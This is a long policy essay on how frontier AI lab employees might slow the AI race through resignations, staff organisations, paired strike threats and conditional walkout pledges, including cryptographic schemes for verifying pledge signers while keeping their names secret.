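Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* argues against stopping unilaterally and raising awareness (SURA), but not against a pause itself. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander divides the possible futures into Plan A, in which people work for a global pause and get one, and Plan C, in which they don't. Plan A requires public awareness, educated politicians and technology to check that everyone has stopped, while Plan C requires companies full of people who take the danger seriously. Alexander objects that SURA gives up much of the chance of surviving Plan C to improve the odds of Plan A, and he suspects that it may not even improve those odds.

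In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes how Plan C would work. The more careful companies race to build a lead over the less careful ones. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up. Under this plan, a safety researcher is most valuable during those final months, when somebody who resigned in 2026 will no longer be at the company.

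Let *p* be the chance of a global pause, *a* the chance that things go well if there is one, and *c* the chance that they go well if there isn't. The overall chance of a good outcome is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*. If a wave of exits raises *p* by a small amount *x* and lowers *c* by a small amount *y*, the disagreement depends on whether *x*(*a* − *c*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*y*, which is roughly the condition for the exits to be worth it.

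This example uses invented values of 10% for *p* and 95% for *a*. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25%, so *c* would be about 75%. The exits must then add 4.5 percentage points to the chance of a pause for every point they take off the chance of surviving without one. Mowshowitz, who is very uncertain, says it is easy to see several ways the risk could be 90% or more. With *c* at 10%, the exits need to add only slightly more than one point for each point lost. Someone who thinks Plan C is nearly hopeless has little to lose by quitting, and much of the argument about SURA is about the value of *c*.

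Alexander told Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, that a really good version of Plan C had at least a 90% chance of working. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment during a lead of six to twelve months. But Alexander's figure assumes a much better world than the one he expects, so it is a poor guide to what one more safety researcher would achieve at a real company under commercial pressure.

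Buterin objects that Plan C fails a version of the golden rule, which says people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. He thinks a world where every group that trusts itself races to build superintelligence first is a bad one. He sees little practical difference between Alexander's plan and openly nationalist calls to win the race, since in both, the good guys accelerate so that the bad guys don't get there first.

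Alexander replied that a mutual pause including governments was his first choice and a pause among the careful companies his second. He rejects pressing the better side to surrender when bargaining fails. He wrote that war is evil, but that he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes this reply at length and offers other comparisons. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them as well.

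Pace's comparison fits better in one respect, because a careful lab that wins the race may still build something it can't control, whereas Ukraine's army doesn't threaten to destroy Ukraine by winning. But how much safer a careful lab would be than a careless one remains an open question. If the difference is large, Alexander has a strong reason to want worried people inside the careful lab.

### Mowshowitz's reply

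Mowshowitz answered on 2 November, taking Alexander's claims in turn and conceding several of them:

| Alexander's claim, in Mowshowitz's summary | Mowshowitz's answer |
|---|---|
| Many actions that help Plan A hurt Plan C | True in general, but often false of the specific actions |
| The two plans need different things | Each of those things helps both plans, though not equally |
| SURA hurts Plan C | Yes if everybody followed it; unclear for one more person |
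| A pause is the best outcome but unlikely, so many of the good outcomes come through Plan C | True, and Alexander's strongest point |
| The right strategy is to support Plan A while preparing for Plan C | True for the world as a whole, not obviously for each person or group |
| SURA wrecks Plan C for the sake of Plan A | Extreme versions can do harm; reasonable ones probably help even Plan C |
| SURA hurts even Plan A | False, on average, for one more exit |
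| Rationalists and effective altruists have reached a consensus for SURA | False; few people hold the full version |

Alexander also listed beliefs someone would need to favour SURA, such as that alignment is nearly hopeless or that racing wastes valuable time. Mowshowitz accepts that racing wastes time and that resignations raise awareness, and says the argument should be about how much. He is unsure whether alignment is nearly hopeless. He adds that SURA could be right even if every belief on the list were false, because the list leaves out other possible reasons.

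Most of his reply depends on the difference between one more person quitting and everyone quitting together. If one of a hundred safety researchers quits, the other ninety-nine carry on and news of her resignation may reach millions of people, but if all hundred quit, the company has no safety team. This is a good answer to Alexander for a single employee, but it gets weaker each time someone acts on it. The tenth resignation will attract less attention than the first, as Fortune's weary tone suggests, and the company will lose just as much experience.

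The case for staying also depends on the employee's job. It is weakest for capabilities researchers who fear extinction, and Alexander's objection to SURA is most convincing when applied to alignment researchers. Coxon worked on pretraining, so his exit reduced the labour going into capabilities, and Plan C lost only a worried person on a capabilities team.

Employees also have options short of quitting. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the companies' part of SURA. In Irving's version, a lab stops capability work on its own terms, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow. An employee could do something similar by asking to move from training models to testing them, so that she stays at the company without contributing to the race.

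### Whether cautious staff leave first

The people most frightened by AI have the strongest reason to resign, so each exit is likely to leave the remaining staff a little less worried on average. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom think the work is too dangerous. Fifty of them resign, and the company replaces them from an applicant pool in which 4% share that view. The lab still has 1,000 researchers, but only 52 are worried. Halberstadt is more pessimistic and expects none of the replacements to care about existential risk.

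OpenAI's history fits the pattern. By August 2024, nearly half of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). The company had dissolved its Superalignment team that May after both of the team's leaders left, even though it had promised the team 20% of its computing power the year before. It lost its AGI Readiness team that October, when Miles Brundage resigned, and disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to The Next Web.

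The direction of causation is less clear. Jan Leike, one of the Superalignment leaders, said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which suggests that his team had lost influence before he resigned. If so, staying would have preserved less than Alexander's argument implies. But OpenAI dissolved the team after its leaders left, which suggests that their presence had protected something. The departure rate of nearly half also means little without the rate for other employees, since the company was growing fast and rivals wanted to hire its staff.

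### What a conditional pledge would change

A conditional pledge avoids much of what Alexander dislikes about SURA. Nobody has to leave a careful lab while a careless one carries on, if the pledge has a threshold at both. Safety researchers can keep working until the pledge takes effect. Halberstadt, who opposes individual resignations from alignment jobs, thinks a resignation coordinated with other employees would carry far more weight than refusing to join a lab.

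The pledge could backfire if it takes effect and the company won't give in. In the example above, all 100 worried researchers might have signed. If they resign together and the company replaces them from the same pool, it ends up with four worried researchers. The pledge would have removed cautious people more thoroughly than years of individual exits. A temporary walkout carries less of this risk than mass resignation because the signers mean to come back, although the company may not let them. Organisers could also let alignment researchers sign a version that commits them only to refuse capability work. They would then have to decide whether those signatures count towards the threshold, because losing a few hours of an alignment researcher's time hurts management much less than losing a pretraining team.

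People who accept the moral argument for quitting will find the pledge inadequate for a different reason. If a pretraining researcher signs in January and the pledge reaches its threshold in December, she has spent the year making the models more capable. If doing so is wrong in itself, a promise to stop later doesn't make it right. And if the organisers keep the names secret until the threshold is reached, outsiders learn little from her signature before then, whereas they learned of Coxon's resignation within a day.

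The two strategies also draw on the same people. Coxon, a pretraining researcher willing to give up all his shares, was the sort of person a pledge needs, but after September he could no longer sign as an Anthropic employee. His exit helped the pledge only if it persuaded at least one colleague to sign who otherwise wouldn't have.

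## Staying in the job and organising colleagues

Someone who signs a pledge can only wait for it to take effect, and the one threat she can then make is to quit. Employees who form a lasting organisation can start small, for example by asking why the company moved computing power away from safety work, and ask for more as they recruit. If management refuses, they can write a public letter, turn down a particular task, stop work for a day or go on strike. If it agrees, they can check whether it keeps its word and threaten to strike if it doesn't.

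### Small demands and repeated threats

OpenAI's researchers have already won some small concessions without a formal organisation. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, had dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which drew on internal Slack messages, credited the staff. Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. The researchers may be overstating their influence, since executives were also responding to a political backlash and had come to see some regulation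 as inevitable. But a threshold pledge could hardly have won any of this, because very few people would promise to resign over a donation.

Small actions also cost each person less. A hypothetical researcher paid $1 million a year would lose about $4,000 by stopping work for a day and $250,000 by staying out for three months, so she has much less to gain from letting her colleagues act without her if the stoppage lasts only a day. The turnout also gives organisers better evidence of people's willingness to act than a survey would. But management sees the turnout too, so a stoppage that attracts only twelve people could do more harm than good.

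Employees can also refuse a task more easily as a group. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* expected that a lone employee who turned down capability work would end up sidelined, with little influence. A manager could not easily work around half of a training team refusing together.

Google DeepMind's history shows why somebody has to keep checking a company's promises. When Google bought the lab in 2014, it agreed that the military would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence the lab built. The board met only once, in 2015, according to Obsolete. The founders tried to break away in 2017, but they stayed after Google responded by raising their pay and their staff's. In 2025 Google dropped a rule against AI applications likely to cause harm.

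If DeepMind's staff had pledged in 2014 to resign when Google broke its promises, they would have had to decide which of these events counted as the breach. In 2016, a staff organisation could simply have asked when the board would next meet, and kept asking. Its members might not have turned down Google's money in 2017, though.

An organisation also remains in place after its first success. If a pledge won a six-month pause, its organisers would have to start collecting signatures again in the seventh month. By then, some signers would have changed jobs and others would feel they had done their part.

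### Alexander's proposal

In his November 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recommends informal groups instead of certified unions. A union in the United States normally needs a majority in a secret ballot to be certified. He says the company must then bargain in good faith, although it doesn't have to agree to anything, and the union faces tighter limits on campaigning about matters outside the workplace. An informal group needs only two employees and a name. He suggests "OpenAI Research Council" for people who find the word "union" too adversarial.

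Alexander claims that US law would stop a company from firing people for belonging to such a group, planning demands together or striking over working conditions. He thinks many safety issues would count as working conditions, including whistleblower protections, audits and the staffing of safety teams. He thinks self-improving AI would count too, because it would take over the researchers' own jobs, and he expects this issue to attract colleagues who don't fear extinction. He does not think staff could argue that the end of the world would worsen their working conditions, because, as he understands the law, a general disaster counts only if it harms those conditions more than it harms everything else.

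For demands unrelated to the workplace, Alexander argues that top AI researchers have leverage because they are hard to replace. Starbucks workers need legal protection because the company could easily replace them, but he expects an AI company to want to negotiate if a dozen top researchers threaten to leave, whatever the law requires. A venture capitalist writing for Brookings similarly argues that power in AI may rest more with the people who build the technology than with chief executives. Some employees have more of this power than others. A dozen people who design training runs can delay a model by stopping work, but if a dozen who test finished models stop, the only effect may be a less safe release. Alexander concedes that a company may hire replacements during a strike and then let the strikers go because it has filled their jobs.

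One of the demands Alexander suggests is ordinary protection against unfair dismissal. Being scarce didn't protect the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October. OpenAI had accused them of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Alexander writes that the accusations now seem false, and he thinks the company was most likely angry about a leak and fired some people close to it. Even if his guess is wrong, an employee organisation could at least have pressed OpenAI to show its evidence to somebody independent.

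Alexander's other demands are about what the companies have promised and what they disclose. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Altman quickly agreed. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Alexander wants staff to hold their employers to September's commitments, for example by setting a deadline for each company to hire independent evaluators with the same access as employees. He also suggests that staff demand to know how their company divides its computing power and how fast AI is speeding up its own development.

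Meeting these demands would make a pause easier to enforce, although none of them is for a pause. A pledge to quit if an employer refuses to pause depends on someone being able to check whether training has stopped. Evaluators with full access could check this, and staff could win them that access long before there was enough support for a strike over the pause itself.

### Paired strike threats

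Alexander also wants staff at rival labs to coordinate their threats. In his example, OpenAI and Anthropic employees each agree to strike if their own employer builds a looped transformer. Looped transformers pass data through the same layers many times, so they can do more of their reasoning internally, where people can't read it.

The threats have to come in pairs because of the companies' incentives. In this table of invented payoffs, OpenAI's result comes first in each cell:

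| | Anthropic holds back | Anthropic builds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI holds back | 0, 0 | −4, 3 |
| OpenAI builds | 3, −4 | −2, −2 |

Without any threat of a strike, each company does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up at −2. Suppose a strike would lower a company's payoff by 6. If only OpenAI's staff threaten one, OpenAI holds back, Anthropic builds, and OpenAI ends up at −4, which is worse than if its staff had done nothing. If the staff of both labs threaten to strike, both companies hold back and end up at 0. The same would happen with any strike that lowers a company's payoff by more than 3. Executives who would build the model only out of fear of a rival should therefore welcome a believable threat against both companies.

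The arrangement works less well if a third company builds the model anyway, because OpenAI and Anthropic would both fall behind it and their staff would face pressure to let them catch up. More broadly, Alexander hopes that two unions could negotiate the beginnings of a pause and force it on their employers, and that a government would later make it part of an international deal.

Secrecy is a more immediate problem. To ask for Anthropic's help, OpenAI's staff would have to reveal that their managers wanted a looped transformer. According to Alexander, the leak that led to October's dismissals was about OpenAI's experiments with this design. Before either company ordered such a design, staff at both companies could reduce the risk by publishing a list of designs they would refuse to build. Each group would then need to watch only its own employer, although calling a strike would still reveal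 to the rival what the company was working on.

Alexander claims that agreements between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies. He is less confident in the footnotes, where he writes that the looped-transformer deal might be on the border of legality, particularly if it looked like a private understanding between Altman and Amodei, and that certified unions would have wider exemptions. He would still welcome borderline cases because he thinks a lawsuit might last longer than the time left before AGI and would bring good publicity, but this may not reassure the researchers who would have to defend it.

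### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Pamela Mishkin announced the coalition on 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, and addressed people wondering whether they should leave too. It began as a small experimental project to create "stronger safeguards", according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times as *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Alexander wrote that by November it was already supporting interested employees and investigating other models of organisation. Neither account names a founder, describes the support in detail or mentions plans for a strike or a pledge.

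The coalition says it aims to help workers collectively hold a company to its safety commitments, which is close to what Alexander wants from a staff organisation. He argues that companies struggle to make believable promises because nobody inside can enforce them. A group that threatened to investigate or protest when a company broke its word would make honest executives' promises more credible. Mishkin has already left OpenAI, so she can speak publicly without risking a job there, but she can't threaten to stop work. The coalition's power depends on people who still work at the labs, and it has not been made public how many of them are members.

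### The vote at Google DeepMind

The British employees who voted to unionise in May 2026 were mostly not asking for a pause. One told The Guardian that reports of a coming deal between Google and the US defence department had particularly motivated them. Another said many colleagues had struggled with what they saw as their complicity in Israel's war in Gaza. Google announced its classified Pentagon contract in April, shortly before news of the vote. The contract allows "any lawful use" of Google's AI. More than 600 Google employees had signed a letter asking the company to refuse such work. Obsolete takes the vote as a sign that staff had lost faith in letters and protests.

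The vote to join a union was an early step towards bargaining with Google, because such a vote doesn't by itself oblige a British employer to bargain. The employer can agree to recognise the union, or the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order recognition if the union has enough support.

Sofia Liguori, one of the organisers, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. According to HR NEWS, a newsletter that draws on her interviews with The Intercept and Democracy Now!, she learned about Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government in 2024, when the company fired American employees who had protested against it. London had no such movement, so she wore a Palestine hoodie to the office and didn't know what else to do. Later a colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons put her in touch with the union organisers.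 They lost a possible member when the colleague left, but the introduction brought in Liguori, who stayed at DeepMind for another year.

In February 2026 she helped organise a demonstration outside the office. The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday for what she called a personal sick-out. In October she resigned, saying that petitions had achieved too little and that staff "should have gone on strike this year".

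She may be right that a strike would have done more than the petitions, but she also described colleagues who would have been hard to persuade to strike. Many accepted that the West had to defend itself against Russia and China. She said DeepMind staff broadly supported refusing to build autonomous weapons or tools for mass surveillance, but were much more divided over military use in general. A majority might have joined a strike against those two uses, while a strike against the whole contract would have split the staff.

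### Who would join, and what they would want

Companies have kept unions rare among well-paid technology workers, partly through generous pay and benefits. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) describes how this began to change at Meta. The company started collecting employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and other computer-use data to train AI. It also moved thousands of people into AI teams and cut about 10% of its workforce. More than 1,600 workers signed a petition against the data collection. One worker in London began organising with United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of the Communication Workers Union. The worker said colleagues had until recently regarded high pay and a chance of layoff as a "fair deal". The worker believed that 500 members would be enough for union recognition.

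This is good evidence that technology workers will organise when a company treats them badly, but weaker evidence that frontier researchers will, since their pay can run to hundreds of millions of dollars and they have much less reason to fear a layoff. Alexander's informal groups partly avoid this problem because they can start without a majority, but they would still need people from the teams that train the models. A few dozen of those people could matter more than 500 members elsewhere in the company.

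Some of those researchers are loyal to their lab and see no reason to organise against it. Alexander answers that an organisation would give a well-meaning company more options. Executives who fear their rivals but want to slow down could accept a paired strike threat, and their promises would be easier to believe if staff could enforce them. This argument should appeal to employees who think their managers would gladly slow down if others did. It won't persuade those who think their lab must reach superintelligence first, because they would see a strike as helping a more dangerous competitor. A group that recruits by promising to help management may also find it hard to oppose management later.

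The objection that members will want things other than a pause is harder to answer. Liguori thinks that talk of "rogue" models distracts people from what executives are choosing to do now. At Meta, the grievances were monitoring and layoffs. Even the automation of AI research, which Alexander considers a good first issue, could lead to the wrong settlement. Researchers who fear for their jobs might accept large severance payments or guaranteed employment and let the company carry on automating.

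Other grievances attract people whom a pause pledge would never reach. If Meta's engineers won't sign a pledge about extinction, a pledge that needs seven labs will fail, but some of those engineers might join a group that opposes keystroke monitoring. Colleagues who are worried about extinction could then argue for a pause within the group. But its members might not all strike for one. If only 60 of a group's 500 members would stop work for a pause, the group can threaten the company with only 60 strikers, and organisers would need a separate vote on striking for a pause to learn that number.

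### Compared with a pledge

| | Threshold pledge | Standing organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of joining | Little at first, then months of pay or the job itself | Regular time, plus the cost of each action a member joins |
| Exposure | Names can stay secret until the pledge takes effect | Organisers have to approach colleagues, so management will probably learn who some of them are |
| Speed | No stoppage until enough people sign, then all of them stop | Two people can make a first demand, but a large strike may take years to prepare |
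| After one use | Organisers have to collect new promises | Members and their contacts remain, unless the company dismisses them |

The pledge is clearly better than organising only on exposure, and it loses part of that advantage if signers have to recruit one another. Which is better on speed depends on how long researchers will keep their leverage. If AI starts to replace them in 2027, as Alexander fears, an organisation founded now may never get beyond small demands. A pledge could in theory get enough signatures within a week of a bad enough incident, and would do so more easily if employees at several labs already knew and trusted each other.

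Organisers could therefore build the group first and use it to run the pledge. Staff at each lab would vote to strike only if enough colleagues at other labs did the same. But management would know who had spoken for the group and would suspect them first of signing.

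## Counting and verifying signers without exposing them

A pledge's main advantage over open organising is secrecy, which depends on how people sign up. Organisers need to know that each signer works at the lab and has signed only once. They also have to hide signers' names until the pledge takes effect, let people withdraw before then, and publish the names afterwards. These aims conflict because the system can't stop someone signing twice unless it can recognise them, and nobody can publish a name later unless somebody has stored it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* offers no real solution and expresses doubt that anyone could check a work email address without some risk.

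The employer is the most obvious threat, because it runs the mail server, the office network and usually the signer's laptop. Companies looking for the source of a leak sometimes count how often each employee opened the leaked document, on the theory that someone struggling with the decision to leak it will reread it. They could just as easily search their logs for visits to a pledge site. An employee who signs without intending to stop work could inflate the count or try to learn who else has signed. The organiser could leak the names or lie about the total. A court could order whoever holds the records to hand them over, for instance if the employer sued. Deleting records limits that risk, but organisers should do it on a fixed schedule from the start, because American courts can punish people who destroy evidence once they expect a lawsuit.

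### Work emails and badges

The simplest check is to email a link to the signer's work address and wait for her to click it. This shows that she controls the address, and counting each address once prevents most double signing. But the message passes through her employer's server, and an administrator who searched for mail from the pledge site could have a nearly complete list of signers within minutes. Sending the link from an inconspicuous address wouldn't help for long, because an infiltrator would receive the same message and could show management what to search for.

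An organiser could instead look at her badge in person, or over a video call to her own phone. This avoids the company's systems but reveals her name and face to the organiser. Badges are easy to fake on camera, and former employees may still have theirs, so a recent payslip would be a sensible second check. Checking 100 people at each of seven labs, at ten minutes per person, would take about 117 hours, which is slow but possible.

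Open letters are easier to verify because most signers want to be seen. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has run several letters about AI, publishes a signature only after an email check, spam and duplicate filtering, and a staff review. It marks a signature as "verified" only after an extra step, such as contacting the person directly or finding a public statement that they signed. Direct contact would suit a pledge, but a public statement would expose the signer. Some letter sites ask signers to vet each other, which in a pledge would reveal names to an infiltrator.

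"Pacing the Frontier" let signers withhold their names but still showed where they worked. In akrolsmir's copy of the list, the 267 anonymous signers appear in entries such as "Anonymous — Meta". Readers could look up most of the named signers but had to trust the organisers that the anonymous ones were real. They had some reason to. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, and fake signatures would have embarrassed them. The organisers also had some control over how names appeared. thezvi recorded that an OpenAI employee known online as roon said he had signed with his real name, but the organisers thought it "cooler" to list him as roon. That was harmless, but people signing a pledge shouldn't have to depend on an organiser to decide which name to print.

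A few false signatures also do less harm to an open letter than to a walkout pledge. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", the February letter about military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The letter would have meant much the same with ten fewer real signatures. But if ten of the 100 signatures that trigger a walkout are false, only ninety people will stop work, and they will do so believing that a hundred will.

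Proof of employment doesn't show what job someone does. akrolsmir's list includes a recruiter and a public-sector account executive at Anthropic. If a pledge counted people like them, it could reach its threshold with very few signers whose absence would delay a model. Organisers could ask for proof of a research role, but every extra fact they record makes a signer easier to identify.

### Information escrows

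An information escrow keeps the names away from the people running the campaign. A third party holds each statement and releases it only if enough others make a matching one. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed this for allegations such as sexual harassment, where the first person to complain takes the greatest risk.

Callisto, an American non-profit, built a working version for reporting sexual assault on college campuses. A student could record what had happened and have the report passed on only if somebody else named the same attacker. Rajan, Qin, Archer and colleagues (2018) described a later design in *Callisto* that kept even the staff from reading a report before there was a match. The software turns the attacker's identity into a secret straight line, and each report contributes one point on it. One point isn't enough to work out the line, but two are, and the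 place where the line crosses the axis gives the key that unlocks both reports.

The same method can work with a higher threshold. A curve of the form *f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*₉₉*x*⁹⁹ takes 100 points to determine, so if each signature supplied one point, the key *k* would stay hidden until the hundredth person signed. But infiltrators' points would count too. If 70 people had signed honestly, an employer could unlock the names by having 30 loyal employees sign as well, and only 70 people would walk out. In the May proposal, every lab has to reach its threshold before any names come out, so one employer could do this alone only if the other labs had already reached theirs.

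After Callisto finds a match, an adviser with legal training talks to each victim separately, and the victim decides what to do next. A similar safeguard would help a pledge. Somebody could check the signers and speak to them before their names become public.

A law firm could act as the escrow without any cryptography, and its lawyers would have a professional duty of confidentiality. But American courts generally don't treat a client's identity as privileged, and the signers' identities are what an employer would want. The signers' protection would also depend on whether they were the firm's clients or only the organisers were.

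Psst, a non-profit that gives tech workers confidential legal advice, is the closest existing service. Its founders have described an encrypted "digital safe" where a worker can leave evidence about their company until others from the same company come forward. To run a pledge, Psst would need to hold promises to stop work rather than evidence, check employment, count signers at several labs and release all the names together. Its lawyers already deal with frightened employees, so organisers could reasonably ask it for help.

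### Cryptographic proof of employment

A blind signature, invented by David Chaum in the early 1980s, lets a checker confirm that somebody works at a lab without being able to recognise her pledge later. The checker has a public key (*e*, *n*) and a secret number *d*, chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*.

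The researcher picks a random token *t* and a random disguise *r*, and sends the checker *t* × *r*ᵉ. After seeing her badge, the checker raises this to the power *d* and returns the result, which equals *t*ᵈ × *r*. She divides by *r* and is left with *t*ᵈ, the checker's signature on her token. Anyone can confirm that it is genuine by raising it to the power *e* and getting *t*. The checker has never seen *t*, so when the token turns up on the pledge site, it can't tell whose it is. (Real systems scramble *t* first, to prevent forgeries.)

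But the checker still knows who asked for a token, and has to keep a record so that nobody gets two. If the tokens can be used only for the pledge, that record is a list of likely signers. Organisers should therefore offer tokens to all lab staff for some wider purpose, such as the survey that would come first under the May proposal. If 1,500 people at a lab collect tokens and 100 of them use theirs to sign, the employer can learn very little from the record.

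In a group signature scheme, a manager enrols the members, any of whom can then sign for the group without revealing which of them signed. An appointed "opener" can later identify the signer. This suits a pledge that eventually publishes its names, but the opener could identify signers before then, so organisers would have to split that power between several people.

A third approach needs no checker. Most companies' mail servers attach a digital signature, known as DKIM, to outgoing messages so that recipients can detect forgeries. A researcher could email a friend about dinner from her work account and get the raw file back. She could then use it to produce a zero-knowledge proof on her own computer, so her employer would see only the email about dinner. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this case, it would show that the lab's server had recently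 signed a message from one of the lab's addresses, without showing which address.

Stopping an employee from signing twice is harder. The usual solution adds a tag calculated from her identity, so any second proof she submits carries the same tag. If the tag is a scrambled email address, her employer can scramble every address on its staff list and look for a match. Andrew Trask counted 10,473 OpenAI staff on LinkedIn (thezvi), and a laptop could try them all in under a second. Calculating the tag from a particular email message makes this harder, but then she can sign again with another message. Several independent servers could instead calculate the tag together from a shared secret, without seeing her address, much as Callisto's later design does with the attacker's identity. She would then have to trust that the servers' owners won't all conspire.

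The email proof also doesn't show whether a signer is a DeepMind researcher or someone who sells advertising at Google. Blind tokens seem better for a first pledge because a human checker can ask people what they work on.

### One design from sign-up to trigger

Suppose organisers want 100 signers at each of several labs. They recruit five trustees from different organisations, and ideally different countries. The trustees create a key to lock messages and split the matching unlocking key so that any three of them, but no fewer, can use it. This is Callisto's method again, with a curve that takes three points to determine. A university running the survey acts as the checker and uses a different signing key for each lab, so that each token shows where its holder works.

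In March a pretraining researcher video-calls the university from her own phone, shows her badge and a payslip, and collects a blind-signed token. She answers the survey. Two weeks later, at home on her own laptop, she connects through Tor, a network that hides where a visitor is connecting from. She writes her name, job and pledge in a statement, locks it with the trustees' key and uploads it with the token. The pledge site checks that the token is valid and hasn't been used to sign before, stores the locked file, and adds one to her lab's count. It also publishes the token so that she can check that she was counted and outsiders can check the total.

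If a signer changes her mind, she sends a withdrawal code that only she has. The site deletes her file, lowers the count and adds her token to a list of cancelled tokens. The trustees must check that list before opening any file, in case a dishonest operator has kept a copy of hers.

Once every lab has enough signatures, the site stops allowing withdrawals and three trustees open the files. They contact each person privately, because a malicious signer could have put a colleague's name in the locked file or typed nonsense. If at least 100 people at each lab confirm, the trustees publish all the names at the same time. If not, they publish nothing and destroy the files.

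| Who | What they know before the trigger |
|---|---|
| The employer | That some staff collected survey tokens, if it finds out, and any count the site publishes |
| The university | Who collected a token, but not who signed |
| The pledge site | How many valid tokens each lab's staff have used, but no names |
| Any two trustees | No names, even with the site's files |
| Any three trustees with the site's files | Every name |

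A court that ordered the university to produce its records would get 1,500 names, mostly of people who never signed. To get the signers' names, an employer would need the site's files and the cooperation of three trustees, so it helps if the trustees live under different legal systems. These measures don't protect a researcher who signs on a work laptop. Meta already collects its employees' keystrokes to train AI, and a company with data like that could identify signers without breaking any encryption.

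The plan also relies on a lot of careful work by volunteers. A mistake in the pledge site's software could expose every signer at once, and few signers could inspect the code. Some might reasonably prefer to trust a lawyer they have met over a system they don't understand.

### What a public count gives away

The "Org. A" labels on the May proposal's public counts probably wouldn't hide the labs' identities. akrolsmir's copy of the letter shows 533 signatures from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. If a tenth as many people at each lab signed a pledge, the counts would be about 53, 33, 19 and 6, and anyone could guess which lab was which. A manager who wanted to be sure could have one loyal employee sign and see which count rose.

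The timing of changes in a pledge's public count can identify signers. The letter's total rose from 1,134 in that copy to 1,171 on the "Pacing the Frontier" site soon afterwards, and nobody could have worked out from the total who the extra 37 people were. But if a pledge's count goes from 41 to 42 at ten past three, and only one employee visited the site from the office network that afternoon, her employer can infer that she signed. Withdrawals can also expose people. Signers should withdraw when they leave the lab, so if somebody resigns on Friday and the count drops by one on Monday, management can infer that she had signed and may start to wonder whether her friends did too. Updating the count once a month would hide most of this timing information.

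Counts for individual teams are much more dangerous. If a site reported that 11 members of a 12-person team had signed, their manager could guess that any one member had signed and have an 11 in 12 chance of being right. If all 12 had signed, the manager would know that everyone had. Organisers shouldn't publish team counts, even though readers could judge better from them than from a company-wide total whether a walkout could stop a training run.

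An employer can also combine the count with what it already knows. By Trask's figures, 546 of Anthropic's 5,567 staff had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Suppose 50 staff signed a pledge and 45 of them had also signed the letter. A letter signer would then have about an 8% chance of being in the pledge, against 0.1% for other staff. That is far from proof, but a suspicious manager could use it to decide whom to investigate first. Jacob Coxon and Sofia Liguori, who both later resigned in protest, had signed the letter under their own names.

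### Whether to show the employer the count

These risks are good reasons to keep the count hidden, but an employer can't respond to a threat it doesn't know about. If 90 researchers are ready to stop work and management thinks there are nine, it has no reason to offer them anything. A hidden count also makes recruitment harder, since someone who would join 80 colleagues but not eight can't tell how many have signed. And if only the organisers can see the total, they will be tempted to exaggerate it.

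A public count has its own drawbacks. A total that stays at seven for three months discourages other people from signing and reassures management that it can ignore the pledge. If the total rises, the company can see the threshold approaching and has time to look for the signers or train their replacements.

Secrecy is less of a drawback if the pledge gives the employer time to respond after the threshold is reached, such as the thirty days in the sample wording earlier. Management would learn the total while it could still pause and avoid a walkout. The trustees could confirm the number on the first day and withhold the names until the last, so that the company could judge the threat without knowing whom to pressure. To help recruitment, the site could announce only when a lab passed 50 signatures and again when it passed 75. This seems better than a live counter or complete silence, although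 a long wait after the first announcement would still show that the pledge had stalled.

### Whether signers would act once named

Publishing the names makes it harder to back out, because colleagues and journalists can see who promised to stop and didn't. But it also puts some people off. About 24% of the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" chose anonymity, which a pledge that eventually names everybody can't offer. If the same share of potential pledge signers refused to be named, then to get 100 signatures organisers would need about 131 people who were willing to pledge.

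Some signers will change their minds when a trustee calls. Suppose the pledge needs 100 people and each signer has a 90% chance of confirming, independently of the others. If exactly 100 have signed, the chance that all of them confirm is about 1 in 38,000. With 110 signatures, the chance that at least 100 confirm is about 45%, and with 120 it is about 99%. Organisers should therefore collect perhaps 20% more signatures than they need before the trustees open anything. They would need a larger margin if news such as a dismissal or a generous pay offer made many signers hesitate at once.

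The trustee's private call weakens the pledge by giving people a last chance to leave. But someone who would back out during that call would probably also have backed out on the morning of the walkout, after her colleagues had given their names.

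## Earlier pledges to resign or refuse work together

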